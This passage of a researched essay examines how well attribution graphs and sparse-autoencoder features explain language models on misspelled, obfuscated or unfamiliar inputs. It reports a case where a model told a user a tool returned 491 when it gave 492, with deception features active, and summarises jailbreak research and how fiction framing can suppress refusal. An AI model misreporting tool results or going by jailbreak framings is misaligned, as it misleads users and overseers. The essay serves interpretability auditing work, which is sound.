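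The graph could help explain Karpathy's case because the mistake came from general features that respond to familiarity. It didn't require a feature for any paper Karpathy had written.

### The developers' list of failures

Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their graphs fail to provide insight:

- The reasoning doesn't come down to one crucial output token.
- The prompt is long. In March 2025, their tools could handle about a hundred tokens.
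- The model takes many internal steps, and the method loses information at each one.
- The prompt contains obscure entities or obfuscated language.
- The question is why the model did *not* do something.
- The answer copies a word from earlier in the prompt.

The researchers expect error nodes to dominate the graph for obscure or obfuscated prompts, making it uninformative. They base this on experience and don't give a failure rate for either kind of prompt. But the initials puzzle shows that a disguised request can still produce a useful graph, so the warning about obfuscation is too broad if it covers every kind of disguise.

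A disguised request can easily meet several of these conditions at once. Instructions for decoding a message make the prompt longer, and the decoding itself adds internal steps. If the disguise works, the auditor will want to know why the model didn't refuse. A dictionary with features for every scrambled word would remove only one of these obstacles.

### More features on misspelled text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested unusual text more systematically in *At the Edge of Understanding*, an ICML paper. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and built no attribution graphs, so their results can show whether an autoencoder's dictionary describes unusual text differently, but not how much of an answer a researcher could trace back to the prompt.

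To make sure typos were new to the model, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected these stories to contain no typos, and trained their SAEs on them too. Each token is a single character, so a typo can't change how a word splits into tokens.

The researchers then added typos to new stories by swapping two neighboring letters in a word, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or getting the capitals wrong. They counted how many different layer 6 features were active over a story. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% above normal when every word had a typo.

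This result is evidence against a simple version of the broken-word hypothesis, because the SAE needed more features to describe the text even though no word in the experiment split into strange fragments. Unusual tokens may add to the problem in models whose tokens are larger pieces of words, but they can't be the whole explanation.

Suresh and colleagues call the additional features "spurious" because the clean text doesn't activate them. Some may well be, but others could accurately describe the garbled text. For example, a feature that means "this word is misspelled" would be accurate there and absent from the clean text. Counting the additional features doesn't show whether they describe a typo accurately or reflect confusion about it.

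They also combined feature use and reconstruction error in an "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, and $s$ the median squared error on the SAE's training text. Feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and was active on a share $p_i$ of the training examples. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. It is about 2.2 for a feature that was active on one example in ten and 6.9 for one active on one in a thousand.

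| Model | Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | TinyStories | 527.9 |
| Small GPT-2 | TinyStories, typos in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TinyStories | 771.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TinyStories, typos in 80% of words | 858.9 |

For a model trained only on simple children's stories, Shakespeare is evidently more unusual than a story with typos in half its words, so unfamiliar style and vocabulary can matter as much as misspelling.

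Suresh and colleagues report that both reconstruction error and the number of active features increased on unusual text, but these averages don't show how much each contributed. This matters for circuit tracing because a researcher can still trace a graph with more active features, though it takes longer to read, whereas the trace stops where the error increases. A CLT could respond in both ways because its number of active features isn't fixed.

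The energy score was very good at detecting heavily misspelled text. With typos in 80% of the words, a threshold two standard deviations above the normal average correctly classified 97.7% of the clean samples and 99.8% of the misspelled ones, though a spellchecker could presumably detect this many typos too. With typos in 20% of the words, the score's AUROC was 82, compared with 76 for an established measure of distance from normal activations.

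### When typos also confuse the model

The researchers ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with 65,536 features that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on chatbot conversations. They added typos to MMLU-CF, a set of multiple-choice exam questions designed to exclude any that models might have seen in training. With typos in 75% of the words, the number of active features rose by about 10% and accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%.

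On the original MMLU questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos. This drop was about twice as large as the one on MMLU-CF, even though the MMLU-CF questions had fifteen times as many typos. Llama may have memorized some of the original questions and failed to recognize the altered versions, so I wouldn't use the larger drop to estimate how much typos impair reading.

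Since the typos disrupted Llama's own processing, we can't tell how many of the extra features come from gaps in the SAE and how many from a real change in the model's reasoning.

More capable models may read garbled text well even where a dictionary fails to describe how they do it. In an August 2025 test, typos in 5% of the words lowered the MMLU score of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, only from 91.3% to 86.5%. The researchers couldn't examine the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a dictionary would still have described them well.

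### Features in successful jailbreaks

Suresh and colleagues also treated jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, as unusual inputs. They gave Llama 9,938 of them, many with elaborate role-play or a false justification. Llama complied with 4,571, as graded by a second language model.

The researchers picked the 100 features that correlated most with jailbreak success and counted how many were active on the last token of each prompt. Successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of them on average, compared with 5.3 for failed ones. This comparison is partly circular, because the features were chosen for being more active when a jailbreak succeeded. Successful jailbreaks also had more active features in total, which is better evidence, but a classifier that used only the count of additional features was right just 68% of the time.

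These jailbreaks are mostly fluent English, so they don't test what happens when words are scrambled. The comparison also includes only successful and failed jailbreaks, not ordinary prompts. Successful jailbreaks might activate more features because they are longer or contain a more complicated story.

Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's attention layers so that the SAE feature activations on successful jailbreaks moved toward the average for failed ones. The success rate on 1,988 new jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed. The features therefore contain useful information about whether Llama will refuse these prompts. The method didn't require understanding individual features, so the result is weaker evidence that they would make a good explanation.

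The same technique seemed to help with text from speech recognition, which contains wrong words and phonetic misspellings. After the adjustment, Llama's accuracy on questions about such text rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But its accuracy on clean versions of the same passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the improvement came from getting better at the task in general. The gap between clean and garbled text narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points.

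### Random text and a misleadingly small gap

Random tokens are about as unusual as an input can be. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) compared them with English web text in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. They kept exactly 64 SAE features active per token, so an unusual input couldn't raise that count. They instead recorded which features were active anywhere in a sample of 6,250 English sequences, then measured how often new inputs activated a feature not on that list.

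Their results imply that in Gemma-2B, under 1% of English inputs and about 9% of random ones activated a feature outside the pool collected from English text. In GPT-2 Small, the share rose from about 1% for English inputs to 12% for random ones. Around nine in ten random inputs, although meaningless, still activated only features that English text had also activated. This is partly because the pool contained almost the whole dictionary (15,985 of 16,384 features for Gemma).

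They also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much this changed the prediction loss. For English, the average change was 0.50 bits in Gemma-2B and 0.22 in GPT-2 Small. For random tokens, it was 0.14 and 0.06.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explain that the SAEs had better numbers on random tokens than on English because neither version of the model could predict random tokens, so their losses were similar. A small difference in loss is informative only if the original model does something sensible with the input. Similarly, a CLT's replacement model may match the original on a garbled prompt only because both predict a common word such as "the".

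### Rare languages

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses both language-specific mechanisms and mechanisms shared across languages. The shared mechanisms were more prevalent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

If this extends to rare languages, a graph might have readable features in the middle and error nodes at both ends. For example, if someone asks in Quechua for the opposite of "small", features shared across languages could represent smallness and opposites, while the steps that read the Quechua words and produce a Quechua answer might lack features.

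As with the garbled word in the small example graph, the replacement score would then be low, while the completeness score could be much higher. Testing this would require graphs for the same question in languages with very different amounts of training text, and evidence that the model understands the question in each one. We can't infer how well Haiku's CLT covers any particular rare language from the existence of shared mechanisms in the model.

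### Evidence from images

Dictionary features can remain useful on some kinds of unusual input. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final outputs of three image models (DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet), using ImageNet's 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. For each model, they trained one simple classifier on the original output and another on the SAE features alone, then tested both on images unlike the training set.

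| Classifier input | New photos | Pencil sketches | Difficult photos | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2, SAE features | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| CLIP | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, SAE features | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
| ResNet | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet, SAE features | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

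For DINOv2, classifiers that used only the SAE's features, without its error, recognized sketches slightly better than classifiers that used the original output. This is evidence that a dictionary can still work on images unlike its training data. But on artistic renditions, which include paintings and cartoons, accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower with the features alone.

The results are more mixed than the paper's claim that SAE features improve generalization. The features did better in only five of the twelve comparisons, and always did worse with ResNet. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet's representations are less general because it was trained only on ImageNet. They also suspect that training the SAEs on ImageNet made its categories easier to predict, which might have given the features an advantage.

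Recognizing a category requires much less information than explaining a computation. A whale feature might be enough to classify a pencil drawing of a whale, even if the dictionary has no features for the lines and shading the model used to identify it. In an attribution graph, that missing information would end up in error nodes between the picture and the "whale" feature.

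## How a graph with little error can still mislead

When the error term is small, the features add up to nearly the right MLP outputs on one prompt, but they may be active for different reasons than the parts of the model they replace. A small error therefore doesn't guarantee *mechanistic faithfulness*, Ameisen and colleagues' term for how closely the replacement's responses to interventions match the original model's.

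### A feature that responds to the wrong property

Suppose every question in a dictionary's training text ends with a question mark, and no other sentence does. One of the model's MLP layers detects the wording of a question and adds 1 unit in a direction that represents "an answer comes next". The dictionary learns a feature that adds the same unit but responds to the question mark. Since the wording and the question mark always occur together in the training text, the reconstruction is perfect, and training doesn't favor a feature that responds to the wording.

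| Prompt | A | B | MLP output | Feature | Error node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the station? | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The station is closed. | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The station is closed? | no | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| where is the station | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the feature contributes +1 and the error node contributes −1, so the total is still exact. But the graph now contains a false cause, the path from the question mark to "an answer comes next", and a correction that nobody can interpret. The scores might hardly change. For example, if a later node also gets 8 units from other features, the error node supplies only 1 of that node's 10 units of input, counted by absolute value.

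The graph for the first row is also wrong, even though it has no error. It traces the answer to the question mark, which the model doesn't use.

Some interventions would also fail to reveal the problem. If a researcher suppresses the feature in the original model, the "answer comes next" signal disappears and the output changes as predicted. That confirms what the feature's output does, but not what activates the feature. To test what activates it, the researcher could delete the question mark from the prompt. According to the graph, the MLP output should then fall to 0, but it would stay at 1.

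Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original model's, and so have large errors on out-of-distribution inputs. They hope that training on broad data and having to match every layer, not just the final output, make this less likely. Broad data helps because it contains more cases where properties that usually occur together appear separately. It helps least with combinations that are rare even in broad data.

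Labels can go wrong in a similar way, because researchers usually write them after looking at ordinary text. On addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can check a feature about harmful requests on every possible input.

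### Simplified models and unfamiliar brackets

This concern is older than circuit tracing. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open, and its second attention layer does this.

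They simplified that layer by keeping only the directions along which its attention vectors varied most in 1,000 training sequences. With four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

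Another simplification made the second layer attend to a single position instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained larger models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed wider for predictions that need an exact rule than for those that many local clues support. Decoding a cipher also needs an exact rule, so it might be a particularly hard case.

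These simplifications are much cruder than a CLT and change attention instead of the MLP layers, so we can infer little about circuit tracing from the size of the gaps. But the experiments show that a simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still diverge from it on unfamiliar ones that the original handles well.

### Good reconstruction, different answers

Transcoder errors that look small in each layer can still change a model's final answer. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the version shown in the table below, the CLTs explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The researchers then replaced the MLP outputs with the CLTs' reconstructions, without correcting the errors,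 and measured the model's accuracy at classifying images.

| Images | Original | CLT in the last 5 layers | CLT in all 12 layers | Per-layer transcoders in all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 62.08% | 51.12% | 53.89% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.10% | 39.12% | 39.54% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.44% | 68.90% | 70.10% |

Accuracy drops with all 12 layers replaced because errors accumulate with depth. The small gain on CIFAR-100 with five layers replaced isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a copy that is more accurate than the original must classify some images differently.

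*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* draws a stronger conclusion from matching outputs. The researchers found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters). They ruled out poor transcoders as the reason because the replacement model had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. High agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the question-mark example, the replacement would agree with the original on every ordinary prompt, but a researcher looking for a feature that detects questions by their wording still wouldn't find one.

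### Comparing predictions with interventions

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions. In graphs for 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence scores in the graphs was 0.72.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the features, one by predicted influence and one by actual effect. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The graphs were therefore fairly good at predicting which effects would be largest, but the correlation doesn't measure how well they predicted the sizes of those effects. The interventions also held MLP outputs fixed over three layers, which guarantees some of the agreement, as explained earlier.

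Another of their tests is closer to the definition of mechanistic faithfulness. They made the same change to the activations of 18L and of its local replacement model, then compared what happened in later layers. If $u$ is the resulting change in the original model and $v$ the change in the local replacement model, the two measures are

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\|u-v\|^2}{\|u\|^2}$$

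One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error can't be lower than $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the length of $v$. So at this point the replacement gets the size of the change roughly right, and most of the error comes from its direction. (This is approximate, since both figures are averages.)

The discrepancies compound over the following layers. The direction gets gradually less accurate, while the size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model treats the normalization denominators as constants. The original model would rescale a vector that had grown too long, but the local replacement model doesn't.

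Larger dictionaries were slightly less faithful in direction and considerably less faithful in magnitude, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better and produce graphs with higher scores. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to those of the CLTs.

The successful case studies, such as replacing Texas with California, used an easier test, which explains why they seem to conflict with these results. The researchers usually changed several features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer where the effect was largest.

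### The same tests on unusual inputs

Nobody seems to have published these tests for misspelled, obscure or obfuscated prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did test how the replacement responds to some unnatural changes to the activations, including random directions, and report cosine similarities of around 0.6 to 0.8 one layer later. These results don't measure how it responds to unusual text.

The closest study is *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), which evaluates transcoders for the small models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. It tests them on recent web pages, company filings and HaluEval, a benchmark of invented answers. Its faithfulness scores depend on how much the model's prediction changes when the features that seem most important are removed, and it doesn't compare attribution graphs.

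On HaluEval, fine-tuning the GPT-2 transcoders brought the outputs closer to the original model's but made the explanation less faithful. The effect of substituting the transcoders on the model's prediction loss fell from 0.047 to 0.011, while the main faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. On the web pages and the filings, fine-tuning also improved the match in outputs, and the main faithfulness score hardly changed.

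Training the dictionary on text similar to the difficult prompt, the obvious remedy for a large error term, could reduce the error and still leave the researcher with a worse explanation. This trade-off may be avoidable, since the paper's proposed method, which adjusts the decoder without further training, did best on all nine GPT-2 measures.

### Does training reward CLTs for skipping steps?

CLTs can also mislead because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in their analogy prompt about Copenhagen. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and they then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model does the same thing as the per-layer graph, the CLT is unfaithful.

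The sparsity penalty may encourage such shortcuts. A feature's penalty is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\|W_{dec}\|\,a)$, where $\|W_{dec}\|$ is the norm of all its decoder vectors together. Suppose $c\,a = 1$ and each decoder vector has length 1. For a feature that writes to one layer, the tanh term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. If the feature also writes to a second layer, the norm rises to $\sqrt{2}$ and the term to 0.89, an increase of 0.13. Activating a separate feature in the second layer would instead add 0.76, about six times as much.

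In a small experiment, researchers built a two-layer network by hand to check whether a CLT would take the shortcut. The network has four inputs, each true (+1) or false (−1), and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating a single feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that also supplied the second layer's output. An attribution graph would lead straight from the inputs to the answer, with no error, although the network itself can't produce the answer without the intermediate step.

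The same researchers found signs of this in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2 (2B), nearly all the contribution to the top output came from the CLT's first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread evenly over the model's depth.

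The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same behavior. Gemma-2 correctly continues the MIT software license's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also influenced the model's output on an invented license. The CLT graph has no such features and suggests pure memorization. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how the model would continue a license it has never seen.

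Critics objected, among other things, that the shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, which the experiment hadn't tested. This would be easy to test with $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, for which the hand-built network outputs 2 although $c$ XOR $d$ is false. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table learned from the 16 normal inputs to do the same. Even if the outputs matched, that wouldn't prove that the mechanisms do, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers.

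Another objection was that the license example might just show one missing feature. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so it is also possible that the CLT graph is right and the per-layer transcoders added a step that Gemma doesn't use. One fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, but someone who tried this on CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. The form of the penalty may therefore be only part of the explanation.

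The toy network shows that a CLT can skip a step with no error, and the Copenhagen and license graphs make it plausible that this happens in language models. How often it happens is unknown.

### Graphs made of neurons

One way to avoid learned features that don't match the model is to use the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does this by keeping only the most active neurons for each token, typically around 50, and setting the rest to zero. Pruning alone worked badly, but adding a trained linear map to the pruned layer's output kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did.

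The pruned neurons replaced the MLPs well, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than the transcoders did. This is the opposite of the result in the image models, where good reconstruction went with poor replacement. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behavior. The comparison favors the neurons somewhat, because training rewarded the linear map for matching the model's predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs.

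They also compared how transcoders and MLP layers respond to very small changes in their input. This response is described by the *Jacobian*, a matrix with one entry for each pair of an input and an output. In Gemma 3 (4B), the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was only about 0.3. Features that closely resemble a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity. With only the other features, it was about 0.05.

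That is what we would expect if many features resembled the question-mark feature, which gives the right output on ordinary text but responds wrongly when the input changes. However, the researchers tested only tiny changes, not interventions, and they used base models and mostly English text. For CLTs, they have only a preliminary result from two small models, in which the features that write most to later layers resemble neurons least.

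A graph that includes every neuron has no error, however unusual the prompt, but it is too large to read, and pruning it reintroduces error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than the Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than some other transcoders.

Many neurons are also hard to label. In an automated test, their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker ones were harder. Neurons are particularly bad at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature that best detected it and looked at the text that activated that feature most. The feature was active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 had to translate the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons that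 each respond to several unrelated things, and no neuron specifically for "red".

An unusual prompt may well activate neurons weakly or in odd combinations, and labels based on the neurons' strongest activations are least reliable in those cases. So an auditor might be unable to tell what the model recognized in a scrambled request, even from a neuron graph with no error nodes.

### Why the model looked where it did

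Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, whether the units are neurons or transcoder features. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt* with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" was copied from earlier in the prompt, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is why Haiku attended to that word.

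Haiku was also asked in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph connects the letter B in the prompt to the answer "B" but omits the step in which Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Both graphs can be uninformative even with a small error term, because the scores treat attention patterns as given and don't measure whether the graph explains them.

Anthropic published a partial solution in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break down the score that determines how strongly an attention head attends from one position to another:

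$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position the head attends from, $x_k$ is the residual stream at a position it may attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. Each $x$ is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ multiplied by their activations $a_i$, plus a constant $b$ and an error $e$. Multiplying this out gives a term for each pair of features, and the largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the head's attention.

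In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' calculation, Haiku predicted other common aunt names instead of "Sally". In the history question, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. Interventions on these features supported that explanation.

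Kamath and colleagues couldn't work out how the "correct answer" features arose, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. Their method also explains the attention score for each position separately, although the attention pattern depends on competition between positions. Because the method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the edges may hold only very close to the original prompt. The researchers chose this design because the alternatives they tried built up more error.

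Attention scores could be especially hard to explain on unusual prompts, because error enters the calculation at both the query and key positions. If features supplied 70% of the relevant signal at each position, pairs of features would account for only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the score.

Attention probably matters in many obfuscated prompts. If a user invents a cipher and includes the key, the model has to look up each symbol in the key, much as it looked up "Sally". A standard attribution graph could have little error and show letters being copied from the key, but not show why the model chose those letters.

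### Features that are not active

A graph also omits features that another part of the model has suppressed. Suppose a refusal feature gets +5 from features for harmful requests and −6 from features for fiction. Its pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. Leaving it out causes no error because it adds nothing to the MLP output. The graph's scores could be perfect even though it omits the most important fact, that the fictional setting prevented a refusal.

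Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. For a disguised request, the natural comparison is the same request in plain words. But removing the disguise changes many other features too, so the list of candidates would be long. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could search for features that would become active if one other feature were removed, but a large CLT has tens of millions of inactive features to search.

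Sometimes a feature seems to be missing because the dictionary has split a concept into many narrower features. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became more specific as the CLT got larger. If an auditor has identified one feature for a concept on ordinary prompts, its absence on a strange prompt may only mean that a different feature for that concept is active.

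### Poems without planning features

The clearest example of an ambiguous absence comes from Anthropic's March 2025 work on rhyming poems. Given the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. Activating features for a different word at that point in 25 poems made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time.

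Planning features turned up in only about half of the poems. The CLT may have missed some, or Haiku may not always have planned. In some poems, Haiku might also have chosen a rhyme sound but not a word. The experiment in 25 poems doesn't settle this, because it shows only that Haiku can follow an inserted plan.

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test for planning in their study of rhyme planning in open models. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must influence the word it writes. A graph with the right features can support both conditions, but the absence of those features doesn't show that either condition is false.

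If error nodes on the line break strongly influenced the final word, planning without a matching feature would be more plausible. If little influence came from that position, planning there would be less likely, though the frozen attention patterns could still hide some of it.

A better test would not use the CLT's features. A researcher could take two poems whose first lines end in the same sound but lead Haiku to different final words, then copy the model's activations on the line break from one poem into the other. If the final word changed to match the poem the activations came from, those activations would have to contain more than the rhyme sound, whether or not the CLT had a feature for that extra information.

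## How coverage should be reported

Lindsey and colleagues counted the poems where they found no planning features, so we know that these features turned up in only about half of the poems. Interpretability papers often don't report such a count. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picking among the field's problems. Papers often show carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics.

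To judge whether a result would hold for unusual inputs, a reader needs answers to five questions:

- How did the researchers choose the prompts, and did they choose them before seeing the graphs?
- How many prompts did they try?
- What counted as a success?
- Who judged that, and what did the judge already know?
- What were the results for each kind of input?

When a paper shows a clear graph for one misspelled request, readers can't tell from the graph how often the method works on such requests. The result is encouraging if the researchers tried only that request, but if they tried 50 and this was the only clear graph, the method failed on the other 49.

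### What published work reports

Lindsey and colleagues are open about how they selected their examples. They call their case studies existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, not that it is common. They also tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the case studies. This prevents them from picking examples because the interventions worked, but they still picked examples whose graphs they could read.

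The developers of circuit tracing report a success rate of about a quarter, but they don't give the number of prompts or break the rate down by kind of input, and they judged the results themselves. They say the method revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but add that they neither wrote down their hypotheses in advance nor made a blinded comparison.

Birardi and Paulo answer more of the five questions. They tested their automatic feature groups on four types of factual question, such as who founded the company that makes a certain product. For each pair of entities, they suppressed one entity's features and amplified the other's to see whether the model would switch to the second entity's answer. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layers.

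| Type of question | Swaps tried | Success with labeled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The method was developed on the state capitals and then applied unchanged to the other three types, so the weaker results for founders and painters are evidence about how far it generalizes. A program counted an attempt as successful if the model's continuation contained the first piece of the target answer.

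The success rates are still somewhat higher than a researcher would get by choosing one setting in advance. For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of feature groups, searched for a better intervention strength if the default failed, and counted the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the comparison is fair.

The experiment is also narrow in scope, since it tests one small model, Gemma-2 (2B), only on short, correctly spelled factual questions with a known two-step structure. It measures how often the feature groups can change an answer, not how often a graph explains one.

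Outside replications can show whether the method works for other people. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained their own CLT for GPT-2 Small and studied how the model completes *The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17*. Previous research had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

They built the graph from this one prompt, listed the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely outputs, and picked by hand the features with especially clear or interesting interpretations. Some of these features promoted larger numbers. But unlike the neurons in the earlier research, the top feature for the output "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would promote 62 even after 90.

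Goodfire's replication is good evidence that another team can find relevant features with a CLT. But the researchers picked the features by hand, so their examples don't show what share of the influential features made sense, and a graph from a different prompt might have led them to different features.

### Attribution graphs in a system card

AI companies publish system cards to describe a new model and the safety tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a large model released that February, uses attribution graphs as one of several tools for investigating worrying behavior.

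In one test, a tool gave the model the wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model was deliberately misreporting the result.

An attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and this answer overrode the tool's. But features for deception and mistakes became active after the model wrote "491", and other methods suggested that the model associated the answer with deception.

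This graph should reassure us less if much of the influence on "491" came from error nodes, but the account of the graph doesn't report how much did. According to the card's description of the method, the researchers used attribution graphs on "some transcripts of interest", but it doesn't give the number of transcripts or how often the graphs were informative.

The same card is more precise about behavioral tests. For one automated audit, Anthropic gives the number of investigations per model (362), names the three models that graded the transcripts, and shows 95% confidence intervals. Attribution graphs take much more work to interpret, so it would be unreasonable to expect 362 of them, but reporting how many were attempted and how many failed would take little extra work.

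The card includes one check of whether an interpretability tool keeps working when conditions change. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. Running the same check on different kinds of text, instead of different snapshots, would show whether the autoencoder represents misspelled or obfuscated prompts less well.

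### Missing selection criteria

Some of the missing information can be found only by rerunning the experiments. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, using an AI evaluator that could run the code. They compared its judgments with those of human experts.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility. This figure overstates the problem, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and many failures were technical, such as missing software packages. But some concerned the choice of examples. In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66, calculated from only a subset of the examples, while the correlation was 0.72 in the replication. The replication's result was better, so leaving examples out hadn't made the agent's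 method look good, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that.

Bai and colleagues also tested an evaluator that could read only the final report. It agreed with human experts far less often than the one that could run the code. This is a reason to publish every prompt with its attribution graph, including the failures.

### How an average hides the hard prompts

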